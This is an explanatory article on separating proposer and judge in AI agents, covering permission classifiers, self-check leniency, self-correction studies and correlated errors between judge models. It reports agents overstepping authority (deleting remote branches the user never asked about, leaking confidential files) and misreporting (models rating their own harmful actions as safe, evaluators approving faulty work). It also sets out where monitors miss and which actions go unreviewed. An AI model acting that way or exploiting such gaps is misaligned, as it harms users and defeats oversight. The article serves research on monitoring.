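# Separating proposer and judge in AI systems: independence, incentives and the cost of checking every step

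## What it means to separate proposer and judge

Many AI systems divide a decision between two components. The proposer produces an answer, a step of reasoning or an action, and the judge decides whether the system accepts it. The judge may be a second model, an ordinary program or a person. Much of the literature calls it a verifier.

The division is easy to see in coding agents, which are language models that work on software projects by issuing commands to a computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, stored either on the user's machine (a local branch) or on a server the team shares (a remote branch). The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them and issued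 a command to delete those. Anthropic now has a second model review such commands before they run. It expects that model to stop this one because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

### The loop from proposal to execution

The agent's model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular command. A surrounding program called the harness carries out the request, and a judge can step in before it does. In the branch case, the harness holds the delete command while the judge examines it.

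The judge sees at least the proposed command and usually part of the conversation, which here would show that the user never mentioned remote branches. It then returns a verdict, in many designs with a reason. If it accepts the command, the harness runs it and passes the output back to the agent. If it rejects the command, the harness does not run it, and the agent receives the refusal instead of the output and has to revise. It might propose deleting only local branches, or ask the user which ones they meant. A revised command goes through the same check. After repeated rejections, the harness can stop the agent and hand the decision to a person, which is called escalation.

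A step is one checkable unit of the agent's work, usually a single tool call, and a gate is a check that an action must pass before it runs. The same loop could run without a second model if the proposer reviewed its own command, in the same turn or a later one, but such self-checks tend to be lenient.

### Two deployed systems

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a separate classifier model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it finds dangerous or unauthorised. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) dates the launch to 24 March 2026. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the default starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

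*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits the files it can change and its access to the network. When it asks to do something outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer agent grants or refuses the request in place of the user.

Before these features existed, the user approved or refused each risky command, so proposer and judge were already separate in both products. The new features change who judges. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation page for the Codex feature, describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

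In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, where no judge checked them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the environment and on how the user has configured the sandbox. The counts also don't show how many of the approvals and denials were correct.

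### Misses and false blocks

A judge can be wrong in two ways, and the costs fall in different places.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good proposal** (deletes the branches the user meant) | Correct acceptance: the work continues | False block: the agent has to retry or ask, and the user loses time |
| **Bad proposal** (deletes branches that colleagues need) | Miss: the deletion runs | Correct rejection: the branches survive |

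Anthropic treats an alarm as the "positive", so it calls a miss a false negative and a false block a false positive. Other authors treat an acceptance as the positive, which reverses the two labels, so "miss" and "false block" are less ambiguous.

Recall is the share of bad proposals that the judge catches, and precision is the share of its rejections that are right. Anthropic measured the classifier's two error rates on separate samples. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's own employees, or about 40 calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, or about nine cases, so its recall was 83%. With so few cases, one more miss would lower recall by about two percentage points.

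Precision depends on how common bad proposals are, as well as on these two rates. Suppose one call in a hundred is bad. Out of 10,000 calls, the classifier would catch 83 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly block about 40 of the 9,900 good ones, so two thirds of its blocks would be correct. If only one call in a thousand were bad, about one in six of its blocks would be correct at the same error rates.

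### Gating, ranking and rewarding

Auto mode and Auto-review both use the judge as a gate, which allows or blocks one proposal at a time. Other systems use a judge to rank candidates. The proposer writes, say, eight versions of a bug fix, the judge scores each one, and the system returns the version with the highest score. If all eight are broken, the system still returns one of them unless the designer has set a minimum score. But some errors that matter in a gate are harmless in ranking. If the judge scores every candidate two points too high, the order stays the same, whereas a gate with the same bias would start letting bad actions through.

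A judge can also supply a reward during training. The training procedure uses the judge's scores to adjust the proposer so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If the judge overrates a bad output, the proposer learns to produce more like it, whereas a gate that misses a bad action lets through only that action.

The word "verification" hides these differences. In *VReAct*, a proposal for building checks into language-model agents, Afoud and Wu (2026) note that researchers use it for reranking, reward models, self-critique and formal proof. Afoud and Wu reserve the word for its software engineering sense, in which a check inspects one piece of work and its verdict is binding.

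### Separation of duty, and why checking can be easier

The idea is much older than language models. Accountants call it separation of duty. The employee who orders goods should not also approve the payment, because a dishonest employee who did both could pay an invented supplier. Clark and Wilson brought the rule into computer security with their 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They divided a purchase into authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising payment. If a different person performs each part, a false entry by one of them will not match the others' records, unless they conspire.

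Twelve years earlier, Saltzer and Schroeder had described a related principle called "separation of privilege" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so one mistake or betrayal is not enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way.

Both principles assume that the key-holders fail independently. Dishonest employees have to collude to defeat the protection, but two language models can make the same mistake without coordinating, because related models tend to share errors. A builder therefore has to test whether the models fail independently.

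Separation of duty explains why a second party should check the work. That party may also have the easier job, because checking a solution can take far less work than finding it. The standard example in mathematics and computer science is factoring. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, someone could divide by each prime number in order, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. Checking that 89 × 97 is 8,633 takes one multiplication. For suitably chosen numbers with many hundreds of digits, no publicly known method can find the factors on an ordinary computer in any practical time, yet the multiplication is still almost instant. This difference in difficulty between producing a correct answer and recognising one is called the generation–verification gap. When the gap is wide, a judge can be useful even if it could never have found the answer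 itself.

The judge's advantage over the proposer depends on the task. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, or check a program by running it against a set of tests, but no calculation can show whether a user wanted a branch deleted. In that case, the judge's advantage is that it has a narrower question to answer. The agent has to work out how to tidy a repository, while the judge only has to decide whether the user authorised this deletion.

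Judging whether a user has authorised an action can be hard. Under Anthropic's configuration guide, the user must ask for the action specifically. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, but "force-push this branch" does. Real conversations often fall between these two cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

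### Four questions about any separate judge

A judge can be separate from the proposer and still add very little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where the researchers had replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers were independent of the agent and free to refuse, but they caught the command only 13.6% of the time. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, so careful owners might do much better. Whether separation achieves anything depends on the answers to four further questions.

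A judge is more useful when its errors differ from the proposer's. If *p* is the share of proposals that are bad and *m* is the share of those bad proposals that the judge accepts, then *p* × *m* is the share of all proposals that are bad and get through. If *p* is 5% and *m* is 20%, the judge cuts the errors that take effect from 5% of proposals to 1%. However, *m* must be measured on this proposer's own mistakes. A judge that misreads "old branches" the same way the agent did will accept nearly every bad command that results, however well it performs on other errors. Error correlation is the tendency of two systems to fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

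A judge needs to see the right evidence. If it sees only the delete command, it cannot know whether the user asked for it. In a test of automated code review, OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code. Extra material can also do harm, for example when the agent's justification for its command persuades the judge.

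What the judge is rewarded for also matters. Trębacz and colleagues say the roles are kept apart in Codex partly because OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. A reviewer with a different job does not face that pressure, but its own incentives may be poor. Its best policy would be to block everything if it were rewarded only for catching problems, or to approve everything if it were rewarded only for uninterrupted work.

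The last question is whether anyone can enforce the verdict. If a rejection is only advice, the agent can ignore it. Saltzer and Schroeder also say that every access should be checked and that the default should be refusal. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode refuses by default, denying an action when a review on Anthropic's servers fails to produce a verdict. But neither Codex nor Claude Code checks every action. Commands that stay inside the Codex sandbox run without review, as do ordinary file edits inside a Claude Code project.

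### A published definition

Afoud and Wu cover part of the same ground with four conditions that a check must meet before they will call it a "verification act":

- V1, externality: the verdict comes from a component distinct from the one that produced the work.
- V2, authority: a controlling program enforces the verdict, so the proposer cannot ignore it.
- V3, pairing: each check inspects work at one level only (the whole request, the plan or a single step), so that a rejection shows where the fault arose.
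- V4, bounded termination: each level allows a finite number of rejections, after which the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

V2 restates the enforcement question, and V3 and V4 usefully address what should happen after a rejection. None of the four concerns the judge's reward. V1 is also weaker than it looks, because a fresh call to the same model with restricted input can satisfy it.

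Afoud and Wu's own pilot study had this weakness. They did 47 runs, all with one small model, on questions that require an agent to chain four facts. The plain agent never produced an answer. A version with checks written in ordinary code answered correctly in eight of ten runs and abstained in the other two. That version also had loop controls, such as refusing to repeat an identical command, and they acknowledge that these alone might explain the difference.

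Another version added model judges that used the same model and settings as the proposer and saw the same tool outputs. These judges rejected every plan they saw and made three other rejections, one of which led to a corrected answer. Afoud and Wu conclude that such a judge technically meets V1 but violates its intent, because it shares the proposer's blind spots. They suggest that a fairer test would either use a stronger model to judge a weaker proposer or limit the judge to questions for which ordinary code can supply the evidence.

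## Deciding whether a separate judge is needed, and of what kind

A builder who wants to check a proposer's work can start by asking the proposer whether it is right. This is the easiest check to run, since it needs no second model and the conversation already contains the task and the answer. Users of coding agents often do this after the agent writes a patch, which is a set of changes to a program. They ask the agent whether the patch is correct and safe to merge.

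### How lenient a self-check is

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether the answer depends on where the patch appears in the conversation. They had models rate patches and other actions on a ten-point scale under three framings:

- Neutral: the patch appears in a new conversation, inside the user's message, and nothing implies that the model wrote it.
- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it within one response.
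- Previous turn: the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it.

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models, mainly on four sets of tasks. In the first, models fixed real software bugs and rated whether each fix was correct. In the second, the researchers planted fake maintainer notes in the code that pushed the model towards insecure code. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed those notes, then asked it to rate the security risk or say whether to merge the patch. The third set had 200 ready-made situations from computer use, such as phishing emails and malware pop-ups. In the fourth, an agent with access to company email could leak confidential documents.

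The bug fixes give the clearest measurement, because the software's own tests show which patches work. Khullar and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own patches in the neutral framing, 0.92 in the previous-turn framing and 0.89 in the same-turn framing. Ratings rose more for broken patches, where leniency does the most harm, than for working ones.

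The other tasks showed larger swings. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted comments when the framing implied that the patch was its own. In the email scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral framing and 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Reversals towards harsher judgements also occurred but were five to ten times rarer.

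Khullar and colleagues tested whether the follow-up question invites generous ratings no matter who wrote the patch. They kept the patches fixed and changed the model that rated them. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. In a new conversation, stating the authorship also made little difference. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt said "you wrote this", named another model or gave no author. In the coding tasks, then, the bias was strongest when the model had actually written the patch and the conversation showed it doing so. Results on other tasks were less consistent. Some models also rated the ready-made computer-use actions leniently, although none of them had produced those actions. On a set of essays written elsewhere, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when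 the essay appeared as their own.

Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably help, at least for Claude Sonnet 4. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the transcript and the action into a new conversation and asking for the judgment there. This takes more computation because the model has to read the material again. They also warn builders against testing a self-check on stored examples from other sources, which can make it look as accurate as a neutral judge when it isn't. Their tests were short and simple, so the size of the effect in an hours-long coding session is unknown.

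Having the same model judge in a new conversation removes one source of leniency, but its gaps in knowledge and reasoning remain. A different model might also have those gaps, or might favour the proposer's style.

### Letting the model correct itself

Builders also use self-checks to get models to correct their own answers, but the early evidence was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, without any outside information about whether the first attempt was right. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Many of the wrong options in that test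 look plausible, and the request to reconsider may have pushed the model towards them.

Earlier researchers had reported gains from similar procedures. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so a correct answer could never turn into a wrong one. When GPT-4 had the answer key to tell it when to stop, its accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%. The models could often find a better answer on a second attempt, but they couldn't tell which of their first answers were wrong.

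Builders can try two cheaper options from the same study before adding a judge. The first is to put the full requirements in the first prompt. On one writing task with fixed requirements, this scored 81.8, and a round of self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. The second is to sample several answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, an older version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine. A debate between copies of the model, which also used nine responses, scored 83.0%.

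Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and often recheck results along the way, so part of the self-check now happens inside the proposer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems, counting everything after a model's first candidate answer as reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. Reflection made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the generated text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These small gains are better than the losses of 2023, but most of the accuracy came from the first answer.

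*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The model's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all of which had formatting faults. Prompts that asked for the cause of a failure and a change of strategy could correct more. However, the experimenters applied those prompts after answers they already knew were wrong, and that information isn't available in deployment.

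Some tasks do suit self-correction. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models a second pass at a range of problems. The best results came on SAT, in which the solver sets each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one takes only substitution. The second pass removed about two thirds of the models' errors on average. At worst, 2.1% of the answers in the test went from right to wrong.

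On harder reasoning problems and expert-level questions, the second pass spoiled as many as 13.25% of the answers. That highest rate came from Claude Haiku 4.5 on a multiple-choice reasoning set, where the second pass corrected 12.75%. In Codenames, a word game, the same model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues did not compare the second pass with a majority vote at equal cost, so some of the gains might be available in other ways.

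A self-check is therefore most useful when the model can test its answer against explicit conditions, which an ordinary program can often test too. For SAT, a few lines of code can check any proposed solution without error.

### A separate evaluator for whole applications

Nobody can check a complete application by substitution. In March 2026 Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, in which the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran describes adding a separate evaluator to this kind of work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) identifies Rajasekaran as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs.

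Rajasekaran found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it, even when a person would plainly see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. He therefore divided the job among three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a full specification, and a generator wrote the code in sprints of one feature each. An evaluator opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would and graded it on several criteria. If any grade fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on what would count as finished.

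Separating the evaluator from the generator did not by itself remove the evaluator's leniency. According to Anthropic's post, in early runs the evaluator would find genuine faults, "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and approve the work. It also tested obvious features but neglected unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before he found the grading reasonable. His case for a separate evaluator rests largely on this experience, in which he found it much easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

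He then gave the same one-sentence request, for a program that lets users make retro video games, to a single agent and to the full harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and $9, and its game did not respond to the controls. The harness took six hours and $200, about 22 times as much, and produced a game he could play, though the physics had some flaws. The planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, well beyond what the single agent attempted, so the differences in cost and quality can't be attributed to the evaluator alone.

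When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the application only after the generator had built it. A music-production program made this way cost $124.70 and took just under four hours. The evaluator made three passes, which together cost $10.39 and took about 25 minutes. In the first pass, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels, although the specification included such features. The two further rounds of building to act on the evaluator's findings cost $42.77.

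Rajasekaran concluded that the evaluator had become overhead on tasks the newer model could do reliably alone but still helped on parts at the edge of the model's ability. His evidence is a few builds, which he judged himself, at the company that sells the model. He did not run the same request many times to see how much the results vary. Still, simple arithmetic leads to the same conclusion.

### When a judge pays for itself

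A judge is worth having when the losses it prevents exceed what it costs to run plus the cost of its false blocks. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are bad, *r* the judge's recall, and *L* the average loss when a bad proposal takes effect. Let *c* be the cost of one check, *f* the share of good proposals that the judge wrongly blocks, and *B* the cost of one false block. Per proposal, the judge prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. It costs *c* every time, and it wrongly blocks a good proposal with probability (1 − *p*) × *f*. The judge pays when

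*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

Suppose a coding agent's judge has the error rates that Anthropic measured for its auto mode classifier, so it catches 83% of bad commands and wrongly blocks 0.4% of good ones. The other figures in this example are invented. One command in a thousand is bad, a bad command does $500 of damage on average, a check costs one cent and a false block wastes $2 of the user's time. The judge prevents 0.001 × 0.83 × $500, or about 41 cents of loss per command. Running it costs 1 cent per command, and false blocks cost about 0.8 cents. The judge is therefore worth using, and would be for any average loss above about $22 per bad command.

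If a better model makes bad commands much rarer and the other figures stay the same, the check is no longer worth running once fewer than about one command in 23,000 is bad. Rajasekaran described this change with Opus 4.6. The generator made fewer of the mistakes that the evaluator was there to catch, though the evaluator hadn't become worse. A builder should therefore repeat the calculation when the proposer changes.

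One can compare two judges by applying the same rule to the differences between them. Suppose a more careful judge costs 10 cents per check, has the same false-block rate and raises recall from 83% to 93%. The extra recall is worth 5 cents per command but costs 9 cents more, so the upgrade would be worthwhile only if the average loss exceeded $900. The comparison should also include better instructions and majority votes, which may reduce *p* for less money.

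The estimate of *L* needs the most care. It should leave out costs that remain after the judge catches an error, such as the $42.77 of rebuilding in the music program, and include rare disasters, which can dominate the average. A judge can have high recall and still be of little value if it catches many small errors but misses the one command that wipes a production database. If losses vary widely, the builder should repeat the calculation for each class of action, using the judge's recall for that class. The builder will typically find that changes to a live database need an expensive judge, while edits to a scratch file need none.

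### What each kind of judge can establish

Recall and cost depend heavily on what does the judging. Builders have five main options, and an acceptance means something different from each.

| Judge | What an acceptance establishes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test, rule or proof checker | The proposal meets conditions that someone wrote down | Conditions that are missing or wrongly stated |
| Prompted model | A general-purpose model read the proposal and did not object | Subtle faults, and leniency |
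| Model trained to judge | The proposal looks sound by the standard the judge learned from its training examples | Unfamiliar cases, and faults that it invents |
| Agent that runs its own checks | The proposal passed checks that the agent devised and carried out | Misread requirements, checks it cannot run, and slowness |
| Person | Someone who can know the purpose of the work agreed to it | Inattention, above all when there are many requests |

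### Tests, rules and proof checkers

An ordinary program gives the same verdict every time and uses almost no compute. In the small pilot by Afoud and Wu, checks in ordinary code produced eight of the nine corrections, and a model judge produced the other. But a program can only detect the faults its author thought to describe. One check in the pilot tests whether the agent's answer occurs anywhere in the documents it retrieved, so a wrong name from the same documents would pass.

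The program can also misread the proposal. The same number can be written in different ways, and the program has to recognise them as equal. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, compares several programs for marking mathematical answers. One of them dropped the exponent when it read *a*², and two others had higher rates of both misses and false blocks than Math-Verify, which could itself go wrong on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers.

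Another weakness of software tests is that they try only some of the possible inputs. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The agent had to write a fast program for finding the dominant eigenvalue of a small matrix and its eigenvector, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The benchmark's two correctness tests each reset the random number generator to the same starting point, so they tried the same single matrix of each size. A separate speed test used 100 more matrices per size but did not check the answers. One agent's program passed every test and received full marks, although it returned a wrong eigenvector for some 2 × 2 matrices. The paper's counterexample has entries of around 10²³, so few users would meet it, but the task's stated condition made no exception for such inputs.

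Proof checkers avoid the problem of untested inputs. A program such as Lean confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier results, so an accepted proof covers every case of the theorem. It cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone trying to prove that there are infinitely many primes means to write "for every number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*" but leaves out "larger than *n*". The checker will accept a proof that uses the prime 2 for every *n*, which does not show that there are infinitely many primes. A person or a model still has to compare the formal statement with the original question.

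### Prompted and trained models

A prompted model is a general-purpose model with instructions to judge. It can answer questions that nobody has written code to check, such as whether a page looks generic or whether an informal proof holds together, but its recall can be surprisingly poor. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests models on proofs that other models wrote and experts marked. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but caught only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, caught 73.3% of the invalid proofs but wrongly rejected 21.1% of the valid ones. The better choice depends on how the decision rule weighs misses against false blocks. In a gate that protects something important, Claude's misses would probably do more harm than GPT-5.5's false blocks.

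Models that were better at writing proofs were not always better at judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Kimi K2.6, an open model, on both of the suite's proof-writing tests, yet Kimi caught 63.1% of the invalid proofs. Judges' reasons were also less reliable than their verdicts. GPT-5.5's score fell from 73.3% to 55.1% when its explanation and location of the error also had to match the experts'. In about a quarter of its correct rejections, it would have sent the proposer to fix the wrong thing.

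Scores from prompted models can also be hard to use because they cluster in a narrow range. Sun and colleagues examined 180 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, that one such judge gave to attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. Of these, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, although every task had both successful and failed attempts. A builder who used such scores as a gate would have to set the threshold within that narrow band, where a small change in wording might reverse the verdict.

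One response is to train a model specifically to judge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned both to write mathematical proofs and to find faults in them. Fault-finders can report faults that don't exist, so the model's developers added a check, called meta-verification, of whether the reported faults were real. They say that it largely reduced the invented ones. The trained judge then helped to teach the proof-writer to examine its own work, which suggests that weak self-checks partly result from how models are trained. However, a trained judge needs marked examples, and one trained on competition proofs may not be able to judge database commands.

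### Agents that run their own checks

An agent acting as judge can test whether a proposal works, rather than having to infer it from reading alone. Sun and colleagues built a system that works out from the task description what a correct result must satisfy, before it receives the proposer's solution or explanation. Separate model calls then devise a way to check each condition, run the check and review the evidence. A fixed program combines the findings into a verdict, and a check that crashes never counts in the proposal's favour. The system caught the faulty eigenvector program this way, finding a counterexample after trying 4,083 matrices.

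Sun and colleagues compared this agent with a prompted judge that used the same underlying model. Each judge chose the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The agent chose a successful attempt for 30 of these and the prompted judge for 24. The prompted method's best published result, which used a different model, corresponds to about 28, so the agent beat the strongest alternative by about two tasks.

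In two of the six failures, the agent checked the result against files that the proposer had left behind. In two more, it read one clause of the task too literally and rejected the only correct attempt. In the last two, it could not run the decisive check because its test environment lacked the necessary software.

The agent also helped while work was still in progress. With it attached, a coding agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, against 63 alone, and 45 of 50 tasks in a security benchmark, against 37. On a sample of 12 hard mathematics problems, the number solved rose from 8 to 11. The coding agent solved 16 Terminal-Bench tasks only with checking and six only without it. Each version attempted each task once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Checking also made runs take about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not test how the unchecked agent would do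 with the same extra time, and the majority votes in Huang's experiments show why that comparison matters.

### People

A person can know things that none of the other judges can observe, such as what the user meant or which colleagues depend on a branch. People also have the authority to accept a risk. However, Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers suggests that many people do not use that knowledge when a permission prompt appears.

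An outside research vendor recruited the testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Each tester saw a dangerous command that existed only in the text of a permission prompt, so nothing harmful could run. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The classifier caught 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused, and it blocked another 800 that they approved. If both had reviewed every command, with either able to stop it, they would have caught 943, six more than the classifier alone. Under the decision rule, adding the testers' review is worthwhile only if an increase in recall of about half a percentage point justifies a person's attention to every prompt.

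Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The study is weaker evidence about people in general because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result and the testers had no stake in the code. The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious, so the study does not show how well either judge would do on commands that are harmful only in context, where a person's knowledge should help most.

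Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, though most prompts probably deserve approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is imperfect because a model graded the harm and the users in each group may have been doing different kinds of work. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips permission checks, which removes the user as judge.

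People intervene more when the decision is larger. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will reflect taste or a change of mind, so the figure does not measure recall. But it suggests that people's attention is better used on a few decisions about what the agent should do than on hundreds of separate commands. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, where the harm from one missed problem can outweigh all the time spent on review.

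## Choosing a judge whose errors differ from the proposer's

Using a second model as the judge does not necessarily provide an independent check. If the same steps are hard for both models, the judge is most likely to fail where the proposer has already failed. Software engineers studied this problem decades before language models existed. For systems such as flight controls, some proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the programs' majority vote decides each output. The most optimistic expectations for the method assumed that the programs would fail independently.

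### Why separate work does not give independent errors

Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985) that programs written by separate teams may not fail independently, even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and an input that causes one team's program to fail is more likely to cause another's to fail.

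The argument also applies to an agent that proposes steps and a judge that checks them. Suppose 90% of the agent's steps are easy and 10% are hard. The agent gets 1% of easy steps and 50% of hard steps wrong, and the judge misjudges steps at the same rates. Within each group, the judge's errors are independent of the agent's.

| Steps | Share of all steps | Proposer errs | Judge errs | Both err |
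|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

If the proposer's and judge's errors were independent across all steps, both would err on 0.35% of steps (5.9% of 5.9%). The true figure is about seven times as high because nearly all the joint failures occur on the hard steps. The judge is correct on 94.1% of steps overall but misses 42.5% of the proposer's errors.

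The error correlation, ρ, expresses this on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that the two always fail together. Let *m* be the share of steps on which each of them errs. (This is an overall error rate, whereas *m* stood for the judge's miss rate earlier.) Both err on a share of steps equal to

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

In the example, ρ is about 0.39. Dividing the expression by *m* gives the judge's miss rate on the proposer's errors, which is *m* + ρ(1 − *m*). If both models improved until each erred on 1% of steps, but ρ stayed at 0.39, the proposer would make fewer errors, but the judge would still miss about 40% of them, a share barely lower than before.

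Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods and may therefore find different inputs hard. If the judge's hard 10% of steps did not overlap with the proposer's, both would err on the same step only 0.11% of the time, less often than if their errors were independent. A builder should therefore look for a judge whose hard steps differ from the proposer's, which may not be the judge with the fewest hard steps.

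### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

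Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Knight, Leveson and a colleague later traced the faults and found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs.

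Supporters of N-version programming, including its originator Algirdas Avižienis, objected that the students were inexperienced and that the experiment had not followed the rigorous development process the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had claimed only that these programs did not fail independently, not that the method was useless. Their data support this narrower claim, since majority votes among three programs failed less than a tenth as often as a single program did on average, but far more often than they would have if the failures had been independent.

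### How far language models' errors overlap

The students worked from the same specification and had some of the same schooling. Language models often share much of their training text and many of their training methods, so there is reason to expect their errors to overlap more than the students' did.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they chose at random among each question's three wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, a judge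 that makes the same mistake as the proposer will accept the wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues found that two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. Pairs of accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers allowed for those shared features. Models from different developers can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

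They then used one model's answers to mark the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from its own developer. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong when it had got the question wrong.

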